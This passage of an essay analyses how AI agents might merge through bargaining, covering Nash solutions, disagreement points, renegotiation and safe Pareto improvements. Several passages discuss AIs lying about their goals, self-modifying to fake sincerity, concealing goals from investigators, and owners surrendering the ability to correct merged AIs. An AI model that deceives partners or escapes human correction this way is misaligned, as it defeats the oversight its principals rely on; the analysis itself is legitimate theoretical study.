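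A coalition may be less consistent than an agent that maximises one function, but Dai had already accepted that rational agents might merge into an irrational one. *Coalitional agency* cites work by Scott Garrabrant, who argues that the result of a bargain between agents needn't obey the usual axioms of rational choice.

Parties that remain distinct after a merger can break the deal. *Coalitional agency* discusses what would make agreements between subagents binding without outside enforcement. Later versions of an agent may come under great pressure to abandon promises that turned out to be harmful mistakes, and the earlier versions may not have been intelligent enough to predict whether the promises would hold. The post suggests that many agents might settle on a habit of keeping commitments because of symmetry, since an agent that breaks its past self's commitments can hardly expect its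 future self to keep the ones it makes now.

This argument is more convincing for one person over time than for two founding agents, because a subagent that expects to stay dominant has little to fear from setting a bad example. The post calls the whole approach speculative and says the existence of such a habit has yet to be established. It also warns that coalitions may decay, as organisations do, when too many parts get a say in every decision. Reorganising from the top could help, but the subagents would need a reason to trust whoever did it.

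### The argument about trust

Several readers, including Dai, objected to Ngo's 2025 proposal. Ngo had started from two agents that each value cake in proportion to the amount, which raises the same difficulty as the paperclips and thumbtacks. He thought a merged agent with equal weights was fragile because it would be indifferent to how the cake was divided, so the slightest incentive could make it give all the cake to one side.

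One commenter saw less of a problem, because an indifferent merged agent could give the cake to whichever founding agent's goal turned out to be easier to satisfy. If each goal is equally likely to be the easier one, both agents can expect slightly more cake than from an even split, although one of them will end up with none. Ngo accepted this but replied that the approach fails once the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal.

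Another commenter objected more generally that, since both agents want to reach the Pareto frontier, they should merge into a single maximiser of a weighted sum of their utilities, tossing a coin where the frontier is flat. Realistic agents don't value everything in simple proportion, so their frontier will usually be curved and they won't need the coin. This answers the cake example well. If the two agents hold the same beliefs, a coalition whose parts make inconsistent decisions wastes something that a single maximiser would not.

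Ngo replied that agents may be unable to build the efficient merger without giving one of them too much power. He compared the problem to a marriage. If each partner makes some of the decisions alone, the decisions will sometimes clash. It would be more efficient for one partner to make all of them while taking the other's interests fully into account, but the other would refuse, because someone with complete power has no incentive to go on considering anyone else. So each keeps some power and they accept the inefficiency, much as countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition. Ngo's argument is strong for the mergers he had in mind, which can only combine agents that already exist. It also explains why the agents might give something up for the right to object later.

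Dai answered with secure joint construction, in which the founding agents give complete power to a new agent they build together, rather than to one of themselves. The new agent's only goal is the agreed sum, so it has no interest of its own in neglecting B. If the founding agents can build and check such a successor, this removes the problem of the untrustworthy partner.

Ngo replied that they can do so only if their source code contains explicit utility functions that they can read and combine. A neural network that nobody can interpret doesn't provide one. Supporters of merging have two answers. The first is that AIs that keep improving themselves may end up with an explicit statement of their values, because it would protect them from manipulation and make cooperation easier. The second is that even without such a statement, AIs might negotiate and build a successor whose values are a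 compromise. But this assumes that they could recognise a compromise once they had built it, which Ngo doubts. Dai's reply therefore works for agents with readable goals, but whether such agents will exist is an open question.

Ngo added that agents could lie about what they want. Suppose A falsely claims that going without cake makes it extremely angry, and demands a bigger share. A can then use secure joint construction to replace itself with an A′ that really does get angry, and so "prove" that it was telling the truth. This changes A's original goal a little, but A may think the extra cake is worth it.

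Dai conceded that a merger couldn't rely on the goals agents report, or even on the goals they visibly have at the time. The agents would have to work out each other's real goals, perhaps from records of how each was trained, and he thought a superintelligent AI could probably make a good guess. Ngo was doubtful, because the AI under investigation would also be more intelligent and so better at lying. An AI's behavior when it was less capable wouldn't settle the matter either, since a sincere change of goals looks much like better concealment. Another commenter suggested that AIs might develop ways to show each other their internals under agreed conditions. Both sides would have reason to do this if it got them a better deal, but nobody in the exchange explained how it would work.

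Lying is a problem for every kind of bargain, including coalitions. A treaty partner who discovers a lie can demand better terms or leave, but after a complete merger B can do neither, and the merged agent has no reason to act for B. The merged agent's formula gives a certain weight to the goal of A′, and A′ really had that goal. Discovering that A acquired the goal dishonestly doesn't lower the merged agent's score.

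B's protection would have to be written into the program from the start, for example as an instruction to investigate both founding agents' histories and correct the weights if either had lied. An agent following this instruction would be carrying out the original terms rather than renegotiating them.

### The people behind the founding agents

If the founding agents acted for people or firms, those people or firms may still exist after any kind of merger. For example, two companies' AI agents could merge completely while the companies, their owners and their customers carried on. They can find the result worse than they expected and want it changed.

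Ngo's historical comparisons suggest that the terms of a merger may never have taken the survivors' wishes into account. He argues that merging is easy for parties whose goals others can understand. Companies can combine because their interests come close to a simple aim, increasing the value of their shares. Royal marriages could unite countries, as in Spain, because each country's complicated interests had been reduced to those of its ruling family, and the marriage guaranteed the family power in the new state. If a small council came to decide the future of advanced AI, a dictatorship could join in exchange for a seat for its dictator. A democracy would find it harder, because its citizens might not want their current leader to have so much power. A king's subjects and a dictatorship's citizens remain after the merger, but the terms were never designed to satisfy them.

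Whether the owners can reopen the terms depends on what control they kept. If an AI's owners can still cut off the merged agent's electricity, they have something to bargain with even though the AI that represented them is gone. The other side would know this and would have reason to refuse a merger that an outsider could undo. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* raised a version of this problem for AIs that let humans correct them. The owners may therefore have to give up that control to get the deal. Secure joint construction, as Dai describes it, only involves monitoring the machines, so the founding agents would need another way to verify that their owners had given up control.

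Dai also worried that the advantages of merging would push humans, or AIs that share human values, to turn themselves into agents with fixed utility functions before they understood what those functions ought to be, a mistake they would later want to correct. Ngo was more hopeful, since few agents would want their goals simplified and they could cooperate to reduce the pressure. Another participant thought the pressure might be weak because the fairly simple goal of keeping people alive and returning their resources later could stand in for complicated human goals. The merged agent's utility function would still be fixed, but living people would decide what to do with their share.

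## What happens to the disagreement point after a merger?

Suppose somebody can still ask for new terms after A and B merge, because the two survive as parts of a coalition or because their owners kept some control over the merged agent. The two sides bargain again over the same unit of resource. A can no longer go back to acting alone if the talks fail, so they need a new disagreement point, and there are several candidates.

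### One bargain, four defaults

The frontier is still the quarter circle uA² + uB² = 1. For a disagreement point (dA, dB), the Nash solution is the point on the circle where

uA² − uB² = dA·uA − dB·uB

With (0.3, 0) this is the equation solved earlier. The table compares the old disagreement point with three others.

| If talks fail | Disagreement point | New utilities (A, B) | A's share of the resource |
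|---|---|---|---|
| Each side gets what it could once have secured alone | (0.3, 0) | (0.786, 0.618) | 62% |
| Both sides get nothing | (0, 0) | (0.707, 0.707) | 50% |
| A deadlock halves both present utilities | (0.393, 0.309) | (0.73, 0.68) | 54% |
| The merged agent carries on as before | (0.786, 0.618) | (0.786, 0.618) | 62% |

The old disagreement point would be the right one if somebody could restore it. A trustee, for instance, could hold resources equal to what A brought to the merger and give them to A if talks failed. A record of what A could once have done isn't enough. A may argue that it deserves credit for giving up its option, but B loses nothing by ignoring that argument unless A can act on it.

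Suppose the merged agent would stop for good without a new agreement, perhaps because each side's owners can cut off its power and would do so. The disagreement point is then nothing for either side, so A's former strength doesn't affect the bargain and the two sides split the resource evenly.

A deadlock is more likely in a coalition whose parts can veto each other's plans, so that only routine work continues while they argue. In Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky's model of impatient bargainers, the disagreement point is what the bargainers get while they are still arguing, whereas in their model of talks that might collapse, it is what they get after the collapse. Deadlock is therefore the right disagreement point for a coalition that can argue indefinitely without falling apart.

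A's share also depends on how much the sides would lose in a deadlock. It would fall from 62% to about 60% if the deadlock reduced each side's present utility by a tenth, and to 50% if they lost everything. If the sides reopened the terms a second time, with another deadlock that halved their utilities, A's share would drop from 54% to about 51%.

Finally, the merged agent may keep following its present formula until every side accepts a new one. This is the natural default for the kind of merged agent Dai described. The present formula is on the frontier, so any other would leave at least one side worse off, and that side would refuse it.

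The old disagreement point, (0.3, 0), and the compromise in force, (0.786, 0.618), lead to the same terms because the Nash solution makes the two weighted gains equal. Every disagreement point on the straight line between them keeps those gains equal, so each gives the 62/38 split. A deadlock in which each side lost half of what it had gained by merging would lie on that line, at (0.543, 0.309), and would not change the terms. The deadlock in the table changes them because A loses half of its whole utility, including half of the 0.3 that it could have had without B.

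The sides' goals, the resource and the bargaining rule are the same in all four cases, so A's share depends only on what happens if they fail to agree. A would like the default to be the old point or the compromise in force, and B would like it to be nothing. They can't settle this by bargaining, because that bargain would need a default too. The default has to come from the facts about who controls the resources and what the merged agent does until they agree.

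An outside option can also set a minimum for acceptable deals instead of serving as a disagreement point. In *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, Ray and Vohra (2024) study bargaining in which groups can threaten to break away. They subtract each party's disagreement payoff from what it gets, as in Nash's solution, but they use what a breakaway group could secure only to rule out deals that would give the group less. Suppose A's 0.3 counted only in this way, and both sides got nothing if they failed to agree. The even split gives A 0.707, which is already more than 0.3, so A's option would not increase its share.

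### Threats that nobody can carry out

In Nash's 1950 model, the disagreement point is fixed before bargaining starts. In his 1953 model, the parties set it by choosing threats. Each party first picks a threat, which is what it will do if they fail to agree. Once both know the threats, each party demands a certain utility. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it demanded. Otherwise, the parties carry out their threats. They choose their threats for the effect on the settlement.

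The demand stage has many equilibria, because any two demands that exactly use up what is available are best replies to each other. Nash therefore needed a further argument to single out his solution. He also suggested a way to choose among the equilibria but didn't pursue it, and Abreu and Pearce formalise that suggestion in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*.

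Suppose that before A and B merged, B could sabotage A, which would lower A's payoff from 0.3 to 0 and B's from 0 to −0.05. If B threatens to do this, the disagreement point moves from (0.3, 0) to (0, −0.05), and B's share of the resource rises from 38% to about 48%. In general, B benefits from a threat if carrying it out would reduce A's payoff by more than B's, after multiplying each loss by that agent's weight in the settlement. B doesn't have to carry out the sabotage as long as A believes that it would.

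But A has reason to doubt B's threat, because if the talks did fail, B would be better off saving its 0.05. Nash avoided this problem by assuming that the parties have to carry out their threats, just as he assumed that they can enforce their agreements. Abreu and Pearce find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties play an infinitely repeated game and can sign contracts.

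In Nash's model, a party chooses its threat from the actions open to it. After the merger, A can no longer secure 0.3 alone, so it can't threaten to, and no commitment device can restore that option. The question of whether the threat is credible therefore doesn't arise.

If neither side can act, the merged agent carries on without a new agreement, so the compromise in force is the disagreement point. The parts of a coalition, however, could threaten to obstruct work, and each would look for an obstruction that hurts the other more than itself. The deadlock in the table, which reduces both sides' utility by the same proportion, is only one possible outcome.

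### Applying Nash's solution again later

The closest established result concerns parties that stay separate but whose alternatives change while they cooperate. Economists model such situations as differential games, in which players act continuously and their actions change a shared quantity, such as a fish stock or the level of air pollution. Haurie (1976), in *A note on nonzero-sum differential games with bargaining solution*, pointed out that the Nash solution, applied directly to a differential game, is not dynamically consistent. If the players calculate the solution at the start, follow it for a while and then recalculate it, they will generally arrive at different terms. Petrosyan (2015), in *Time-consistency*, explains that this happens because the solution depends on what each player could guarantee itself alone, which changes as the game proceeds.

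For example, suppose two firms can earn a combined 100 a year for two years by cooperating. If they never cooperated, firm 1 would earn 40 a year and firm 2 would earn 20, so the disagreement point for the two years is (80, 40). Cooperation adds 80, which Nash's solution divides equally, giving the firms totals of 120 and 80. They agree to take 60 and 40 each year.

During the first year, firm 2 learns enough from its partner to earn 30 alone in the second year. If the firms bargain again then, the disagreement point for the second year is (40, 30) and the solution is (55, 45) instead of the (60, 40) they had agreed on. Firm 2 would still rather keep the old agreement than leave, since 40 is more than 30. If it had learned enough to earn 50 alone, it would prefer to leave, and the solution for the second year would be (45, 55).

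Hoof (2020), in *On a class of linear-state differential games*, uses separate terms for these two ways an agreement can fail. An agreement is subgame individually rational if nobody would do better by leaving it at any point in the game. It is time consistent if renegotiating it later yields the original terms. The firms' agreement fails only time consistency when firm 2 can earn 30 alone, and fails both conditions when firm 2 can earn 50.

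The survey *Time Consistency in Cooperative Differential Games* (2001) lists time consistency, dynamic stability, agreeability and acceptability as headings under which researchers have studied whether an agreement stays individually rational. Marín-Solano (2022), in *Dynamic Bargaining and Time-Consistency in Linear-State and Homogeneous Linear-Quadratic Cooperative Differential Games*, calls an agreement time-consistent if every player continues to do at least as well as it would without cooperation, as long as everyone has followed the plan. An agreement is agreeable if the same holds even after players have departed from the plan. Neither property guarantees that renegotiation would return the original terms.

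The 62/38 compromise gives A and B at least as much as any of the four disagreement points in the table, so neither would prefer a breakdown to the present terms. But if the default is either a deadlock that halves both utilities or nothing for both sides, the compromise is not time consistent in Hoof's sense, and B can want to reopen it.

The problem doesn't arise in some games. Marín-Solano considers countries that benefit from their own emissions and suffer damage in proportion to the total stock of pollution. An additional tonne in the air does a country the same harm whether or not it cooperates. Its gain from cooperating is therefore the same at every level of pollution, and later talks start from the same gains as the original ones. Hoof proves that in a class of games like this, if the players may agree only on constant strategies, any agreement that is individually rational at the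 start remains so and is also time consistent. A merger is very different from this case, because it removes the founding agents' alternatives while greatly increasing what they have together.

### Remedies, and the outside options they need

The parties can keep an agreement stable by changing when they get paid. If firm 2 will be able to earn 50 alone in the second year, the Nash solution for that year will be (45, 55). The firms could therefore plan to take 75 and 25 in the first year, then 45 and 55 in the second. Their totals are still 120 and 80, but bargaining again after a year would not change the second-year split. Petrosyan's general rule is that each payment to a player should equal what the bargaining rule awards that player for the rest of the game now, minus what it will award at the next stage.

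In his numerical example, four players move in turn. Each can end the game by taking 5 and leaving nothing for the others. If nobody does, each gets 3 at the end. To prevent anyone from taking the 5, the players pay each other amounts based on the Shapley value, a rule that rewards players for what they add to every possible group. Player 1, who moves first, immediately receives about 5.2 from the others. Player 2 pays most of this but receives about 4.4 when its own turn comes. At its turn, each player can expect more than 5 from continuing. After the last turn, nobody can end the game early, so the rule gives everyone 3. By then Player 1 can no longer take the 5, but it has already been compensated for giving up that option.

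*Pareto-optimal Nash Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Non-transferable Utility*, by Petrosyan and Yeung, gives a similar formula. It spreads a player's total gain from cooperating evenly over time, and at each moment adds any value the player's outside option has just lost or subtracts any it has gained. The player's remaining payments are then always worth at least as much as leaving. However, the payments needn't match what the players are earning at the time. Under this formula, firm 1 would get 60 in both years and firm 2 would get 10 and then 70, so the firms would have to save 30 of the first year's profit.

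This idea also applies to mergers. A's outside option falls from 0.3 to nothing when it hands over its resources, so under the formula, A should receive a payment worth 0.3 to it at that moment. Suppose that as they merge, the founding agents irrevocably spend 9% of the resource on A's goal, which is worth 0.3 to A. If later talks failed and the rest of the resource were lost, A's goal would still have its 9% and B's would have nothing. The disagreement point would again be (0.3, 0), and new talks would lead to the 62/38 split again, counting the 9% as part of A's share.

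The payment replaces the outside option that A gave up. It must happen at the same time as the handover, since A could otherwise take the 9% and refuse to merge. It must also be irreversible, which not every goal allows. With a different default, such as a deadlock, the founding agents would need a different payment.

Parties that can't pay each other can vary the weights instead. In *On Subgame Consistent Solution for NTU Cooperative Stochastic Dynamic Games*, Yeung and Petrosyan have the players choose new weights at every stage so that the agreed rule, which may be the Nash solution, always holds for the rest of the game. The calculation works backwards from the last stage and requires knowing, at each stage, what every player would get without cooperation from then on.

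Varying the weights over time is inefficient. Suppose a merged agent has one unit of resource to divide in each of two years, and splits it 62/38 between A and B in the first year and evenly in the second. A's total utility is then 1.493 and B's is 1.325. A constant split of about 56/44 would give A the same total and B slightly more, 1.331. Yeung and Petrosyan accept such losses because there may be no constant weights that keep every player willing to cooperate throughout, and they consider reaching an agreement more important than full efficiency.

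After a complete merger, the outside options that would set the new weights no longer exist. If the founding agents treat both options as worth zero, the rule gives equal weights from the moment of the merger. A would still agree to merge, because 0.707 is better than its outside option of 0.3, but that option would not have improved its terms. The merged agent's goal would also have to include the schedule of weights from the start, or the agent would resist each change.

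Recursive bargaining makes renegotiation part of the solution. Gerhard Sorger proposed a version in 2006, and Marín-Solano describes two later ones, in which the players can reopen their agreement at every moment. In one, if they ever fail to agree, cooperation ends forever. With equally strong bargainers, each player's weight is one over its current gain from cooperating, as in the original merger, but the players keep recalculating it. The result is agreeable by construction. But the threat to end cooperation is credible only if the players can't restart their talks, and both would want to restart them, like the players in the prisoner's dilemma.

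In the other version, talks can restart immediately, so the players threaten to stop cooperating only for an instant. This threat is credible, but it no longer ensures that everyone does at least as well as they would without cooperation. Both versions require players who can act for themselves, whether forever or briefly. The parts of a coalition might be able to deadlock by refusing to cooperate for a while, but founding agents that have shut down can't. Of the remedies considered here, only advance payments can compensate A for an outside option that won't exist later.

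### When the last agreement becomes the default

If the compromise in force is the default, one round of Nash bargaining leaves it unchanged. Repeated bargaining may change it if each new division becomes the default for the next round. Economists have studied legislatures this way since the 1980s, assuming that the previous division of a budget stays in force whenever a proposal fails. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) adds the possibility of open conflict.

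In Pei's model, two players divide a new unit of some perishable good in every period. Each can stay flexible or take a small deduction from its payoff to commit to demanding a fixed share of at least half. Commitments are hard to back out of, like a union leader's public promise to resign unless wages rise by 50%. A committed player gets its demand if the other is flexible. If both commit and their demands add up to more than the whole unit, neither gets any of that period's good. If both are flexible, they repeat their last successful division.

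Pei first assumes that the players' actions don't affect the default, and looks at equilibria in which behaviour depends only on the current default. In these equilibria, no player ever commits to less than the whole good. With the square-root utilities of A and B, the players' average payoffs add up to at most 1, compared with 1.41 if they always shared equally.

When each division does become the next default, there are equilibria in which very patient players with very low costs of commitment share equally in almost every period. A player who lets the other take everything even once sets a precedent and can expect almost nothing afterwards. So each player nearly always commits to half, despite the small cost, because this protects it from a demand for more. These equilibria don't rely on wasteful punishments, and whatever the current default, the players could gain almost nothing by renegotiating.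 Pei points out that this requirement on renegotiation is neither stronger nor weaker than Farrell and Maskin's, since it compares payoffs with the Pareto frontier itself but has to hold only in the limit.

The theorem covers any initial default that gives both players something, so A and B could move from a 62/38 split to equal shares, even though the default favours A. But B could also end up with almost nothing. In the equilibrium that Pei constructs for players who start with equal shares, a player who somehow fell to 38% would give in to a demand for everything from then on. The outcome depends on how each player expects the other to respond.

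Keeping the present terms as the default therefore protects those terms only if the sides can do little to each other. In every period, Pei's players can commit themselves and destroy what they are dividing, and the parts of a coalition might have similar powers. After a complete merger, the merged agent alone decides how to use the resource, so no rival commitments can set a new precedent.

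## Could every side gain from reopening the compromise?

So far, A and B have wanted to move the division in opposite directions, so the side that would lose has had good reason to refuse. But if the compromise wasted something both could use, both could gain from changing it. A change of terms that every side prefers is called a joint reopening. It requires no threats or outside options, only someone who notices the waste. However, a merged agent that correctly maximises a weighted sum of its founders' utilities usually leaves no such waste.

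### Why no later change suits both founding agents

The merged agent follows a plan, which is a complete set of instructions for what to do after everything it might observe. Of all possible plans, it follows the one with the highest score

wA·E[uA] + wB·E[uB]

where E[uA] is A's expected utility, the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. Suppose that both weights are positive, that the founding agents agree about the probabilities, and that the merged agent updates these by the ordinary rules as it learns.

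Now suppose that somebody finds an improvement later. The merged agent has made a series of observations, h, which had probability p at the start. A different way of continuing from there would raise A's expected utility by a and B's by b, where neither number is negative and at least one is positive. The founding agents could have included this change from the beginning, by adding an instruction to switch if h occurs. The revised plan would have outscored the original by

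p(wA·a + wB·b)

which is positive. But the original plan had the highest score, so no such improvement exists.

The proof requires the weights to stay constant. If a merged agent's weights change on a set schedule, every side can still gain from reopening the compromise, as in the earlier two-year example.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves a general version for a machine that acts repeatedly for two players. If the players have the same beliefs, a plan is efficient exactly when, at every step, it maximises a fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities given the machine's observations so far.

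An efficient plan can still leave one founding agent with regrets. If the resource turns out to be useful only for A's goal, the merged agent will spend all of it on that goal. B would want to reopen the terms if it still existed, but A would not.

The merged agent therefore meets the central condition of weak renegotiation-proofness. It even exceeds what the definition requires, because no feasible continuation would be better for both founding agents. But it meets the condition trivially, since a complete merger leaves neither punishments nor players who could agree to drop them.

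### When the founding agents disagree about the facts

The proof assumes that both founding agents assign the same probability p to h. If they disagree, they may not want a sum with fixed weights.

Critch gives the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The cake will look either red or green to the robot's sensors. Alice is 90% sure of red and Bob is 90% sure of green. They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. By their own beliefs, each then expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 they would get from splitting the cake evenly.

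A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum can't do this. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, it always cuts the cake in half. Outside that range, it favours the same person whatever the colour. At either boundary, two divisions score equally, but even if the robot uses the colour to choose between them, one of the two people can expect no more than 20.

To see what an efficient machine would do instead, let each founding agent judge the plan by its own beliefs. A's expected utility is the sum, over everything the machine might observe, of the probability that A gives to the observation times A's expected utility after it. The same goes for B. The part of the total score that depends on what the machine does after observing h is therefore

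wA·pA·E[uA after h] + wB·pB·E[uB after h]

where pA and pB are the probabilities that A and B gave to h, and each expectation uses that agent's own beliefs. After h, the machine acts as if the weights were wA·pA and wB·pB. Weight shifts towards the founding agent that predicted the observation better.

Suppose A and B start with equal weights of 0.5, and A gave a probability of 0.9 to what the machine observed while B gave it 0.3. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.45 and 0.15, which rescale to new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the machine had observed the opposite, the products would have been 0.05 and 0.35, and the new weights 0.125 and 0.875.

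With the square-root utilities used earlier, each goal's share of the resource is proportional to the square of its weight. A's goal therefore gets 90% of the resource in the first case and 2% in the second. Based on their own beliefs, A expects a utility of about 0.87 from this plan and B expects about 0.79. Each would get 0.71 from an even split, so both would agree to the plan.

Either A or B will regret the agreement once the machine has made its observation. If it observes what A expected, B's goal is left with 10%. The machine is still maximising a sum with positive weights, now 0.75 and 0.25, so the proof still applies, and any change that helped B would hurt A. The new weights don't mean that the machine has reopened the terms, because the agreed plan already contained both divisions and the observation determined which one it would use.

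Critch compares such a machine to a device for settling bets, and the stakes can become very large. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and the machine makes ten independent observations that A thought three times as likely as B did. The weights would then be about 59,000 to 1 in A's favor.

If the founding agents, Alice and Bob, overlooked their disagreement and built a machine with fixed, equal weights, they missed a joint gain that is still available until the cake appears. Before then, both would like to switch to the bet, but afterwards one of them wouldn't.

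The players must also know each other's beliefs and still not want to change their own, an assumption Critch calls critical. If Bob were sure of green because he had already tested the sensor, Alice would change her mind when she learned this and would no longer want to bet.

Dai noticed in 2008 that differing beliefs could prevent a merger. Suppose two AIs find a locked safe and can try combinations for a dollar each. Each values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. Alone, each would try its own guess, with an expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A merged agent that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a probability of 0.45. Trying one would then have an expected value of only 1.35, less than the 2 available elsewhere, so the merged agent would leave the safe alone. The AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge.

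The shifting weights solve the problem. A merged agent that kept both sets of beliefs could try both combinations and use the contents for the goal of whichever AI had guessed correctly. Each AI would expect 2.7 again, so merging would not make it worse off.

### When only one goal can succeed

In Dai's other example, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its product and 0 otherwise, so they can't both succeed. Dividing the universe in half would satisfy neither, but they still have something to gain from cooperating because a war could ruin both.

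Suppose a merged agent could reach the paperclip goal with probability 0.95 or the staple goal with probability 0.94. If it maximises the sum of the two utilities, it will make paperclips, and the staple AI, foreseeing this, will refuse to merge. The staple AI should agree only if the merger gives it a chance of success close to one half.

A coin toss between the two goals provides that chance, giving the paperclip AI a 0.475 probability of success and the staple AI 0.47. But a merged agent that is already maximising the sum would rather go straight for paperclips, which scores 0.95, than toss the coin, which scores 0.945. This is why Dai thought a merger might require an irrational agent. The founding agents can avoid this problem by having the program toss the coin before it adopts a goal. Critch's proofs similarly rely on a machine that can draw a random number at the start, use it to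 choose a plan, and keep to that plan.

Ngo objects that whoever loses the toss will have a strong incentive to back out, since it gets nothing from keeping its word. The timing of the toss determines whether it can. If the founding agents toss the coin before they hand over their resources, the loser can keep what it has. They can prevent this by putting the toss inside the successor's program, to run only after both have shut down, so neither will be around to learn that it lost. Ngo's objection stands in a coalition, or where the owners of the losing AI could still interfere.

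Only the side that lost the lottery would gain from backing out, however. If the paperclip AI won and the merged agent tossed the coin again, the staple AI's chance of success would rise from 0 to 0.47, but the paperclip AI's would fall from 0.95 to 0.475.

The compromise may have left a possible gain unused, though, because the losing goal now has a weight of zero. In a slightly different example, the staple AI would get a utility of 0.1 from having 40% of the universe. The merged agent needs only 60% for its paperclips and has no reason to care about the rest, so it might leave the rest idle. Turning the idle part into staples would help one side without hurting the other.

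The earlier proof doesn't rule this out. If B's weight is zero and a change helps only B, then wA·a + wB·b is zero, so the revised plan scores no higher than the original. Weak renegotiation-proofness doesn't rule it out either, since it covers only changes that make every player strictly better off. Critch's definition of efficiency also allows zero weights, and he points out that a machine that serves one player and ignores the other satisfies it. The founding agents could avoid the waste by giving the losing goal a very small weight, such as 0.01, which would put the spare 40% to use and hardly affect the pursuit of paperclips.

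### Mistakes and surprises

Real joint gains can arise when the merged agent isn't maximising the sum its founders intended. The agent that reproduced Bill and Jack's deal from Nash's example multiplied Bill's values by 5 and Jack's by 12. If somebody had recorded the pen as worth 1 to Bill when it is worth 10, the agent would compare 5 for Bill with 12 for Jack and leave the pen with Jack. Bill's gain from the deal would fall from 12 to 2, while Jack's would rise from 5 to 6.

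Bill and Jack would now both benefit from a trade. The knife, which Bill received in the deal, is worth 6 to him and 2 to Jack. If Bill swaps it for the pen, he gains 4 and Jack gains 1. But the agent won't make the swap, because its mistaken record shows the total falling by 13. It can't detect the error in its formula by checking its decisions against that same formula.

Events that nobody foresaw can also create joint gains. In the proof, a later improvement raises the plan's score by an amount proportional to p, the probability of the observations that lead to it. If the founding agents gave those observations zero probability, nothing the plan does after them affects its score, so the plan with the highest score might contain absurd instructions for such cases.

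A merged agent that makes a new plan after the surprise may do better, but only if its formula still makes sense. Suppose the agent formed by B and the medieval believer learns that there are no souls, but keeps setting aside 62% of the resource for getting souls into heaven, which benefits nobody. Both founders would probably have approved of splitting that share equally between B's goal and preventing torture, which the believer might have accepted as a substitute. Economists call an agreement with gaps like this an incomplete contract.

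Surprises don't always give every side something to gain from reopening the compromise. If the merged agent had instead responded to the news by giving everything to B's goal, only the believer would have had a complaint.

### Programs that can renegotiate

Errors and surprises would do less harm if agents automatically replaced a bad outcome with one better for everyone. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study programs that do this. Two players each submit a program to act for them, and each program can read the other's code.

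In one example, two AI assistants choose a time for their principals to meet. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the principals don't meet and both get 0. This can easily happen, because each assistant may insist on its own principal's favourite slot, expecting the other to give in.

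A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program, called its default, and works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it follows its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
3. It looks for a replacement that is at least as good for both players.
4. If both programs have chosen the same replacement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

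The assistants could use such programs to meet in slot 3 whenever they would otherwise have missed each other. This is a safe Pareto improvement, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) defines as a change to a game that leaves all players better off with certainty. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea for players who send delegates to act for them and can't put probabilities on what those delegates will do. For example, two parties that would otherwise go to war over territory could tell their delegates to hold a lottery instead, with each side having the same chance of winning as in the war.

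DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, applies renegotiation programs to a negotiation over what values to give a successor, which is close to a merger. One agent demands a 50% share of the successor's values, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get that share. With ordinary programs, the device goes off. With renegotiation programs, the agents make the same demands, but when these turn out to be incompatible, each tries to take over without using the device. The agents still fail to merge, but the programs have improved the disagreement point.

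The programs can improve the outcome only if they choose the same replacement, and the players may also disagree about which one to choose. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of acceptable replacements, which can depend on what the other program would accept. If the sets overlap, an agreed rule picks one of the best outcomes in the overlap. They argue that, under certain assumptions, each player will be willing to accept enough outcomes to guarantee that each player gets at least as much as in the efficient outcome that player likes least. For the two principals, that minimum is 1 each, which is what slot 3 gives them.

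This guarantee would help A and B much less. The efficient outcome that each side likes least gives the whole resource to the other, so the guaranteed minimum is zero for both. That would rule out the sabotage B threatened earlier, which would have left B at −0.05, but it would not improve on the deadlock or any other default they might face after merging.

The guarantee also requires each player to be certain that the other won't bargain harder against it because it is willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues called their conditions mild, arguing that nobody gains from punishing an opponent for offering a better fallback. However, DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with noticing that the program offers its fallback to any program of the right type, however aggressive, so the other side has little to lose by demanding more. Offering the fallback only if the other side doesn't bargain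 harder would probably solve this, but DiGiovanni had not yet confirmed it formally. By July 2026, the three researchers were describing their assumptions about beliefs as arguably strong.

The players must also commit independently and be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to programs that nobody submitted. An agent that expects a failed negotiation to do less damage may demand more from the start. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, an agent demands 60% whether or not its opponent agrees to renegotiate, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the opponent would refuse.

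### Could a merged agent check its own compromise?

A merged agent could follow a similar rule. The founding agents would store copies of their utility functions separately from the formula that guides the merged agent. Before acting on a plan, the merged agent would look for an alternative that scored higher on at least one of the stored functions and lower on neither. If it found one, it would switch to it.

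When the merged agent is correctly maximising a sum of these same functions with positive weights, the search will never find anything, and the rule's only drawback is the time spent searching. The rule becomes useful when the formula no longer matches the copies. If Bill's stored function still valued the pen at 10, the merged agent would discover that swapping the pen for the knife would benefit both Bill and Jack, and that it could also turn the spare 40% of the universe into staples.

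The founding agents would have to include the rule from the start. A merged agent without the rule would have no reason to adopt it later, because the swap is a loss under the mistaken formula. DiGiovanni describes a similar danger for AI developers. If they forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval, and a war then wipes out humanity, the AI cannot make even a change that would reduce the harm from further conflict.

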